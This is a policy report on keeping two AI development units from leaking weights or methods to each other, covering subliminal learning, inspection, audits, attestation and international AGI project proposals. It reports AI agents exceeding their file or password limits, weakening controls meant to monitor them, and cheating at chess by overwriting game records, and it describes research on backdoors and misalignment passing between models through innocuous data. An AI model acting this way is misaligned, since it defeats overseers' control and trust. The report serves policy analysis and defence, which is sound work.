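According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, to help build training environments and study model architectures. A unit that kept its promise not to distil its partner's model could still use it to speed up its own research. This would be hard to forbid, because the reason to have access is to get help with technical work.

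The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. If one partner did this to another, the receiving partner's government, which already worries about sabotage, couldn't tell a defensive alteration from a hostile one. It would be more honest to limit the partner to a few narrow tasks, cap the number of requests and withhold the model's reasoning, though each of these measures also makes the model less useful.

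### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An inspector may not be able to make model-written data safe to let through a firewall by removing everything about forbidden subjects. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model could acquire a teacher model's trait by training on teacher-written data with no apparent connection to that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

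Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves, it named them in 50.4 percent at the most effective setting with its usual prompt.

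A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for owls equals the first weight, and the number it outputs equals the sum of both. The teacher and the student each start with weights of 1 and 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight to 1.2, so it outputs 2.2 instead of 2. The student is then trained to output 2.2. Because both weights affect the sum equally, standard training raises both to 1.1. The student's preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's, although it was trained only on numbers. A student that started with weights of 0.5 and 2.5 would output 3, so the same training would lower both weights and reduce its preference for owls.

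Cloud and colleagues' theory generalizes this. If the student starts close enough to the teacher, a training step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument assumes a single step, whereas real training takes many.

Liking wolves is harmless, and a developer could produce that preference with a one-line instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills and hidden behaviour could pass in the same way. They removed anything related to the trait from the data, and each student started from the same model as its teacher.

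| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Teacher's result | Student's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters in a text | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name | About 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% in French | 23.5% in French | 0% with men's names |
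| Cheated in a chess game that it could win only by cheating | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| Predicted the outputs of a small random neural network | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 unrelated answers | 92% of the variation explained | 38% explained | Almost no valid answers before training |

For a firewall, the letter counting represents a leaked ability, and the switch to French represents a backdoor triggered by a woman's name. No student matched its teacher. The students in the last three rows also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave several possible tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, the student learned nothing about the random network except the format of the answers. The backdoor passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number sequences,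 and the student answered in French at most 17 percent of the time.

A teacher model can make a student model misaligned without writing its training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the students wrote their own answers to harmless questions, and a teacher that gave harmful advice only scored the tokens they chose. The students still became misaligned, more strongly than when they trained on text the teacher had written. One unit could therefore affect another's model by supplying only scores.

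### How much a common base model matters

The base model is the one developers start from before further training. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit with letter counting. A Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent after training on a Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 percent after training on an ordinary Qwen model's. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the task.

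Later work has weakened this rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They counted a trial as a success if the student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group. When the teacher and student shared a base model, 97 percent of trials succeeded, and the median gain in successful trials was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few gains were much larger, up to 61 points.

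Using different base models for the teacher and student gave much less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 such pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites evidence that traits can pass between different models through text if the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

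Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Students trained under a prompt that called them ChatGPT named wolves in up to 97.9 percent of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent when the prompt called them Qwen. This makes accidental transfer less likely to cause trouble, but a government that tests a model under the wrong prompt could miss the effect.

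If a company split itself into two units, both would probably start from its existing base model, which is the riskiest case. The units might then want to exchange data that looks harmless, such as practice problems or examples of polite refusals. If a model wrote that data, searching it for forbidden words would not show whether it carried a skill or a backdoor. The units could ban transfers of model-written training data, or each could train its own base model at great expense. Separate base models would offer less protection if the units exchanged probabilities or scores.

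Subliminal learning is a smaller risk to secrecy than ordinary distillation. Researchers have had partial success using it to pass on narrow abilities, but nobody has shown that it can convey a training method. A unit that wanted to leak information would have easier ways to do it. Tampering is the greater concern, because a backdoor that works a quarter of the time can still do harm. Encouragingly, Askin and colleagues found that further training on good answers to almost any single kind of task restored their models' behaviour. However, they were correcting openly bad advice, and a backdoor that stays hidden until triggered may be harder to remove.

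### How long a method stays secret

A unit may also discover a method itself or read about someone else's discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. Four months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot each described a method that gave broadly similar results.

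OpenAI had kept its method secret for longer than that, because the project was already at an early stage when Reuters reported on it in November 2023. Most of that time was before the release. Rivals learn from a release which approach works, so they can stop spending money on others. A firewall would therefore protect a method best while the unit kept the resulting model to itself, and much less once the model was on sale.

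The example isn't clear evidence of independent discovery. The three US agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to build R1, its January 2025 model, which would explain some of the model's ability. But Moonshot released a similar method in the same week, so at least two companies had working versions within four months of the preview.

AI tools are probably shortening these delays. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) reports eleven experiments in which Claude Code, a programming agent, worked on published algorithms. The agent could write working programs from the descriptions in papers, and in one biology case it reported making the software about ten times faster on typical data. The researchers did not run the code independently or check it line by line. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent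 called Faraday that tries to reproduce a paper's results with the original figure removed, and its attempts improve within a single session. Both studies deal with published methods. They suggest that a unit could quickly use a published or leaked idea, but they don't measure how fast it would rediscover a secret one.

If better methods keep halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, a unit whose methods were all four months ahead could match its rival with about 29 percent less computing power. A government would have to weigh this valuable but temporary advantage against the permanent drawbacks of separation. If research sped up, each month of lead would represent more progress, but rivals would also catch up sooner. The evidence from o1 concerns one famous method that everyone was trying to copy. Obscure improvements might stay secret for years, since rivals wouldn't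 know to look for them.

### Agents whose permissions are in the code

AI agents could strengthen some barriers. Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that a bank's Chinese wall depends on employees obeying it, whereas a programmer can build an agent that cannot open a forbidden file, even if it is told to or offered a reward.

Waites built a writing system on this principle. One agent drafts a document, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the quality of the argument without access to the sources. In 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. On average, drafts that eventually passed needed 4.3 rounds of revision. One task required the system to invent material, and after five rounds it stopped trying and proposed alternatives.

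These results show that separate roles can catch errors, but they are weak evidence about secrecy. All the agents came from one family of models, there was no control group, and nobody tried to break the barrier. The system also lets information through by design. The third agent can't open the sources, but it reads drafts based on them, so it learns whatever the first agent includes. Brewer and Nash's write rule prevents this kind of indirect leak, which limits on what an agent may open will not stop.

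Agents have one clear advantage over human staff, who can't forget what they know when they change units. An operator can delete an agent's working memory and start a fresh copy for the other unit. This works as long as nobody has trained the model on what the first copy processed. A manager could also give each unit its own copy, so that no copy has access to both units' secrets.

Waites's argument works only if the code has no mistakes and the agent can't change it. Developers have reported agents that used files or passwords outside their assigned limits, or that weakened the controls meant to monitor them. Some agents in the chess experiments won by overwriting the record of the game. A capable programming agent may find a gap that the system's designers missed, especially if a forbidden file would help with a difficult task. The system's owner can also change the access list, so the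 code can't stop a leak that the owner wants.

### One agent on both sides

Suppose both units use the same coding assistant, which keeps notes so that users don't have to repeat themselves. An engineer in the first unit spends a week learning that a certain training method fails, and the assistant stores a note about it. When an engineer in the second unit suggests the same method, the assistant recommends against it. The second engineer saves a week of work without the two engineers ever communicating.

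Separate memory for each unit would prevent this, provided the company running the assistant also keeps the units' records apart. The units may not know which company that is. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its answers. Some contained confidential data from large companies and government-linked organizations. In other cases, a Chinese company secretly passed its users' requests to Claude. Those users were sending information to a foreign company they had not chosen and probably didn't know was involved.

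Information can also cross a barrier when agents talk to each other. Askin and colleagues cite research in which subliminal learning occurred through dialogue between agents. If two agents negotiated shared chip time and developers later trained on the transcript, it might transmit information beyond the schedule.

Later training is the hardest of these problems to control. The developer of a shared assistant may want to use both units' conversations to improve its next model. Before training, an access list can keep the two sets of files apart. Training combines their contents in one set of weights, and an engineer can't restrict access to one unit's share of them. The new model might never repeat one unit's secret word for word but still suggest the right experiment to the other. The Copenhagen biologists' complaint about Claude raised this possibility, which Anthropic denied. To rule it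 out, a developer would have to exclude both units' conversations from all training, along with any summaries, grades or practice problems that another model had made from them.

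## How outsiders can check a barrier

A government that hosts one AI unit can see little of the other directly, and a leak between the units could be anything from a two-terabyte file to a remark over lunch. Inspectors can look for leaks in several ways, but each relies on the honesty of the company, the inspector, an informant or a chipmaker.

### Resident monitors

The most direct way to check a barrier is to station people inside the company, where they can read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices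 using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Monitors can notice things that documents don't record, such as managers treating the access rules as a joke. But they can't observe everything. If a unit holds 500 technical meetings a week and six monitors each attend ten different ones, they hear only 12 percent. Anyone who wants to pass on a secret can also wait until the monitors leave.

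*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. For a barrier between countries, the lack of authority is probably the most serious problem, because a company that decided to leak could first revoke the monitors' access. A government could make that access a condition of letting the company operate, but only on its own territory.

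### Auditing the records

Auditors can also check messages, transfer logs and access lists after the fact. A large company produces far too many for people to read, so auditors usually take a random sample. If a share *r* of all messages are breaches and the auditors read *n* messages, their chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If one in every 1,000 messages is a breach, a random sample of 3,000 messages has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one breach. That chance is nearly the same whether the company sent a hundred thousand messages or a hundred million.

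If auditors read a sample of 3,000 messages and find no breaches, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one message in 1,000 is a breach. A unit that sends a million messages a month could still send hundreds of breaches within that limit, and one is enough to pass on a training method. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every breach they read. If they recognize only half, and one message in 1,000 is a breach, their chance of catching at least one in the sample falls from 95 to 78 percent.

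Sampling log entries is nearly useless for detecting the copying of a single weights file. If one entry in a log of 10 million records the copying, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it. Auditors would have to examine 95 percent of the log for a 95 percent chance of finding it. They would do better to check every large transfer, since few are as big as a two-terabyte weights file, and to add up what each person sends over time. An employee who copied the file at one gigabyte a day to avoid attention would need about five and a half years. Neither check would catch someone who carried the file out of the building on a disk.

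AI models make it affordable to read every message. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million innocent messages, three full-time reviewers each reading 200 a day could check all 10,000 in a month. However, the model would need a list of the secret methods, so whoever ran it would have that list too.

Auditors also depend on the company to keep complete records, and UnitedHealth had no access logs for part of the relevant period. Auditors can test for gaps by comparing records from separate systems, such as badge scans and login locations, because a company that wanted to hide something would have to falsify both.

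### Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade inspecting the products of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker it did not fully trust. Huawei was a major supplier to British networks. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its work programme.

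According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), HCSEC had 39 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code, the version of a program that engineers write and can read. In 2020 they produced 30 reports, 24 of them on individual products. The head of the NCSC chaired the board that oversaw the centre, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

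The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that HCSEC had provided assurance that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. The board's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered only "limited assurance".

One reason was that inspectors read source code, but networks run binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler makes from it. To confirm that the two match, inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the file in the network. The NCSC wanted the centre to do this routinely for every product, but the centre could not yet do so. Commsrisk pointed out that the networks might therefore have been running different software from what the centre had examined. Another problem, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, was that Huawei did not sufficiently control the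 security-critical software it took from other companies.

The board gave limited assurance again in 2019 and reported further significant defects. Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws rules out Chinese state* that the board did not attribute these defects to Chinese state interference. For eight builds in 2020, Huawei supplied source code that inspectors could easily match to the shipped product. It promised full matching from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened, for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

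The inspectors had source code, high clearances and a largely cooperative company, but Huawei's engineering was too poor for them to vouch for its products in the long term. Poor engineering also makes tampering harder to find, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an accidental one.

Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it found that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late and had let the document delegating authority to the centre's director expire in December. The board decided that neither had done any harm. But the board had agreed to exclude several subjects from the audit, including who could enter the building and who could access its computers. Ernst & Young could therefore report that the centre's managers ran their own budget and hiring, but it could not determine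 whether Huawei could read the centre's files.

In July 2020 the government told British operators to stop buying certain Huawei products. New American sanctions had changed how Huawei could make its equipment, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance. A decision in a third country could likewise make a barrier between two AI units impossible to check.

Code inspection helps against tampering but does little for secrecy. For AI, it also covers only part of the product. Oracle had trouble with the volume of TikTok's code, but people can read code, whereas nobody can read a trillion weights and see whether they contain a backdoor. The nearest equivalent to checking that a binary matches its source code would be to rerun parts of the training and check that they produce the same weights. Suppose a company saved its model 1,000 times during training, and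 inspectors reran 20 of the stretches between saves. If the company had secretly added malicious documents in one stretch, the inspectors would have a 2 percent chance of choosing it. If the documents were in the declared training data from the start, the inspectors would find a perfect match even if they reran all of the training.

### Whistleblowers

Much of what the public knows about failed barriers comes from insiders. Employees recorded TikTok's meetings, and people who had worked on Microsoft's digital escorts described them to reporters. Insiders hear conversations that aren't logged, and they often know why a manager broke the rules. They can also be mistaken or resentful, so an investigator has to check their accounts against other evidence.

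An employee who reports a leak of AI research may have to describe a training method to show that it crossed the barrier, and describing it to the wrong government would itself be a leak. The two governments could set up an office in advance with staff authorized to hear such reports, but it would be of little use in a country whose government had ordered the leak.

### Decoys

An inspector can also plant false information and see whether it turns up on the other side. In one version, the inspector gives each reader a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. If the text has ten places with two possible wordings each, there are 1,024 possible copies.

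An invented research result could be even more useful. Suppose one unit's notes include a false claim that an odd setting of 0.0137 makes training faster. If the other unit then tries 0.0137, it has very probably seen the notes, because it is unlikely to have invented the same false method. A true method would be weaker evidence, since two good teams may find it independently.

Inspectors can mark data in a similar way by adding a long random number to one unit's training files. If the other unit's model can complete the number, someone has almost certainly trained it on those files, because the chance of guessing 20 random digits is one in a hundred billion billion. Failure to complete the number proves little, since models don't memorize everything that appears only once in their training data.

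Decoy records work only if the people who might leak them don't know which records are false, so an outsider would have to write them. That outsider would need to understand the research well enough to make them plausible. The unit's own engineers might also waste time on a false result. Decoys also wouldn't reveal a leak if a researcher passed on one true idea by telephone.

### Comparing the two units' models

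If one unit copied the other's weights, the two models would probably still resemble each other after further training. Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights. A tester can measure how closely the weights match with a correlation, which is 1 for identical sets of weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a million unrelated weights, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction (one divided by the square root of a million), so a correlation of 0.01 would be far too large to be an accident.

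A thief could disguise the copy by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without affecting the answers. The tester would then have to search for an order that made the two models' weights match.

The comparison is harder if both units started from the same base model, as they probably would after a company split in two, because their models would be strongly correlated even without a leak. The tester could subtract the base model's weights from both and compare only the changes each unit made since the split. Those changes might still be somewhat similar without a leak, because both units would be training on much the same public text.

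A tester without access to the weights can compare the two models' answers instead. Suppose both models get the same 90 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If each model picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree on about 30 questions. Agreement on 80 would suggest a common source, which could be distillation or common misconceptions on the internet.

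None of these tests would detect a leaked training method, because a unit that used the method to train a new model from scratch would have weights unrelated to its partner's. The tests also assume that each unit submits the model it actually uses.

### Signed reports from hardware

Remote attestation, a signed report of the software a computer is running, depends on a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside each chip. When the computer starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together with its key, so the outsider can tell that the report is new. The outsider then checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

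Secure hardware can also encrypt a computer's memory so that even the owner can't easily read it. A company could encrypt its weights so that only computers running approved software could use them. Cloud providers already sell services of this kind.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so someone still has to inspect the program for flaws. It also provides no information about a computer that sends no report. The outsider has to trust the chipmaker too. Most leading AI chips come from American companies, and another government might suspect those companies of having shared their keys.

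The computer's owner, who may be the person under suspicion, has physical access to it. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device that cost less than $1,000 read the data passing between a processor and its memory. On some Intel machines, they recovered the secret keys used to sign attestation reports, which would let someone forge a report.

A newer approach uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and later prove that a particular answer came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is too high to prove every answer. If that figure applies to computing cost, proving one randomly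 chosen answer in 1,000 would raise the total by 7 to 10 percent.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules that limit the pace of AI development. For a firewall, the proofs could confirm that a unit uses the model it submitted for comparison. They can't show that the unit has no second model or that nobody has copied the first.

### A data centre that both governments have checked

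In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, propose a way to run such tests without revealing either side's secrets. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and create a mutually verified data centre, whose equipment and software both sides had examined.

Two AI units could use such a centre to compare their models without either government seeing the other's model. Both governments would first read the comparison program and agree on what it may reveal. Each unit would then send its encrypted weights, and the program would report only whether the models appeared related. The centre would erase the weights afterwards.

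Each government would still worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. The governments could choose 50 of the centre's 1,000 chips at random and take them apart. If someone had altered 50 chips, the inspection would find at least one of them about 93 percent of the time, but if someone had altered only one, the chance of finding it would be 5 percent.

The answers can also leak information. Each yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 1,000 carefully chosen questions could extract up to 125 bytes, which is more than half the length of a short description of a training method. The governments would need to limit the number of tests and who may design them.

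Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres and that militaries will use AI for secret work. It covers computing but not conversations between engineers.

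### Auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but take less on trust at the higher ones, where they examine the whole organization, including its information security. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

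Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody can yet perform a level 4 audit. A government that suspects the owner wants to leak therefore cannot get the audit it needs. Existing audits are more useful against carelessness. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a government would need to repeat the audit whenever the units reorganized or changed their software.

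METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 give a good idea of what auditors can achieve. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. They could check Anthropic's reasoning but had no independent way to confirm that the report was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

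A second METR team had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

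This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

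Readers could not check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered.

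In the spring METR had examined a different risk, that AI agents might operate outside their developers' control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since information about how a company speeds up its research is far more valuable to its rivals. An audit of an AI firewall would cover this kind of information, so heavy redaction is likely to be normal.

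Anthropic has since changed the terms for METR's resident team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto publication, although EconoTimes notes that it can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI risk, because companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. These problems are smaller for a specific claim about a firewall, such as that only two buildings hold usable copies of the weights, but they apply fully to a claim that one unit's research methods did not influence the other.

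### How the methods compare

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Method | Careless employees | Company that gains from leaking | State that compels a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident monitors | Good | Limited; staff can talk elsewhere | Poor; the state can expel them |
| Sampling of records | Good for frequent breaches | Poor; the company keeps the records | Poor |
| Code inspection | Good for flaws, not for leaks | Limited; tampering can look accidental | Limited, for the same reason |
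| Whistleblowers | Fair | Fair if many people know | Poor; reporting may be a crime |
| Decoys | Good for documents and data | Fair if managers can't identify them | Fair, on the same condition |
| Model comparison | Good for weights | Good for weights if the unit submits its real model | Same, if the state allows the test |
| Remote attestation | Good for weights | Fair; the owner can tamper with the hardware | Poor if the state controls the site or the chipmaker |
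| Mutually verified data centre | Good for files, once built | Potentially good for files | Potentially good for files |
| Audits at current levels | Good | Limited; they can't rule out deception | Poor |

Several of these checks together could make it difficult to move weights unnoticed. To detect leaks of training methods, a government would depend mainly on monitors, whistleblowers and decoys, all of which become less useful when the state on the other side of the barrier wants the leak.

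### Proving that nothing leaked

Inspectors can prove a leak with a single document, but they cannot rule one out just because they found nothing. How much a clean inspection should reassure a government depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a leak. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the units are leaking. If the inspection would have caught nine leaks in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If it would have caught only two in ten, the chance falls only to about 26 percent. A thorough search for copied weights might catch close to nine leaks in ten, but a search for leaks through conversations about training methods would probably catch fewer than two in ten.

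Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by counting the approved computers and confirming that the weights work only on those, but nobody can inventory what researchers know. Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips for a similar reason. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data or algorithms.

Inspectors may also be unable to recognize a leak without knowing the secret. Suppose an inspector reads a message that recommends a longer first stage of training. The message may be ordinary advice, or it may reveal the other unit's most valuable discovery. The inspector can't tell which without knowing what the other unit has discovered, and the barrier is supposed to keep that information from the inspector's government. A monitor with access to both units could tell, but would then hold both sets of secrets, like a bank executive who sits above the wall.

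Cryptography helps answer exact questions. For example, a mutually verified data centre could check whether two files match without showing them to anyone. There is no comparable way to calculate whether one person's idea influenced another's.

The units could make later disputes easier to settle by publishing a hash of their research notes every week. Each hash would reveal nothing about the notes, but it would later show that they existed by that date. If one government suspected a leak, a neutral expert could read the notes, check them against the hashes and see when each idea first appeared. However, like clean-room records, the notes could not rule out that a researcher had written up a tip as original work.

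## Proposals for segregated or escrowed frontier development

Inspectors have a much better chance of controlling files and chips than of controlling what researchers tell each other. Most published plans for joint frontier AI development are consistent with this, since they let the participating countries share training methods but try to stop any one country from taking the model for itself. The barriers in these plans keep non-members out of the project. Segregated development would also need barriers inside the project, between units that answer to rival governments, so the plans are useful mainly for their ideas about weights, chips and shared control.

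### Forethought's nine founders

The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project would contract its work to one or more AI companies.

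Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. "If technically feasible", the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI.

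The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the second condition. Without it, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone, because companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought all 23 percent of the shares open to later members, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percent. This would give it 67.5 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

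The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds some doubts in its footnotes. The United States might well refuse the kill switches. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought another country was breaking the agreement. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than the author had expected.

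The model for the plan is Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. In 1973 a new agreement capped the US share at 40 percent. The United States had the technology to build a network alone, so its acceptance of these terms is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes accept limits on its control. But the satellite network needed ground stations abroad, whereas a country that seized an AI model could run it at home. Intelsat also gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, so it never had to keep them from learning each other's methods.

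### A partnership without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than its member countries. Members would pool computing power, staff and data, and regularly share research findings, including trade secrets. The founding members would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or release them to everyone.

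The plan is mainly a defence against dependence on foreign suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to use as little foreign-owned computing power as possible, because a foreign provider might copy data, tamper with a model or cut off access. European organizations lost access this way in June 2026. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that Anthropic gave organizations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Claude Mythos 5 model on 2 June. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and it lifted the order on 1 July. The model was already running under American control, so the US government did not have to seize anything.

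*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on a service that foreigners operate from having a model that a country can run itself. It also reports that Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model, whose weights are public. A country with a copy of the weights therefore still needs suitable hardware.

The partnership would be short of chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model, would let Europe combine its chips but would not increase their number. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a more modest joint effort that does not try to match the two leading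 countries in every part of AI.

### Projects under American control

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. The US government would consult the allies, but they would probably have no votes, and their main power would be to withdraw. Belfield partly models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States gets first access to the most advanced capabilities.

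Belfield considers spreading the data centres over several countries but sees drawbacks. Training would be slower and more expensive. In one experiment he cites, distributed training of a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Information would also be harder to protect, and the project would be less able to show outsiders that it had no secret training run.

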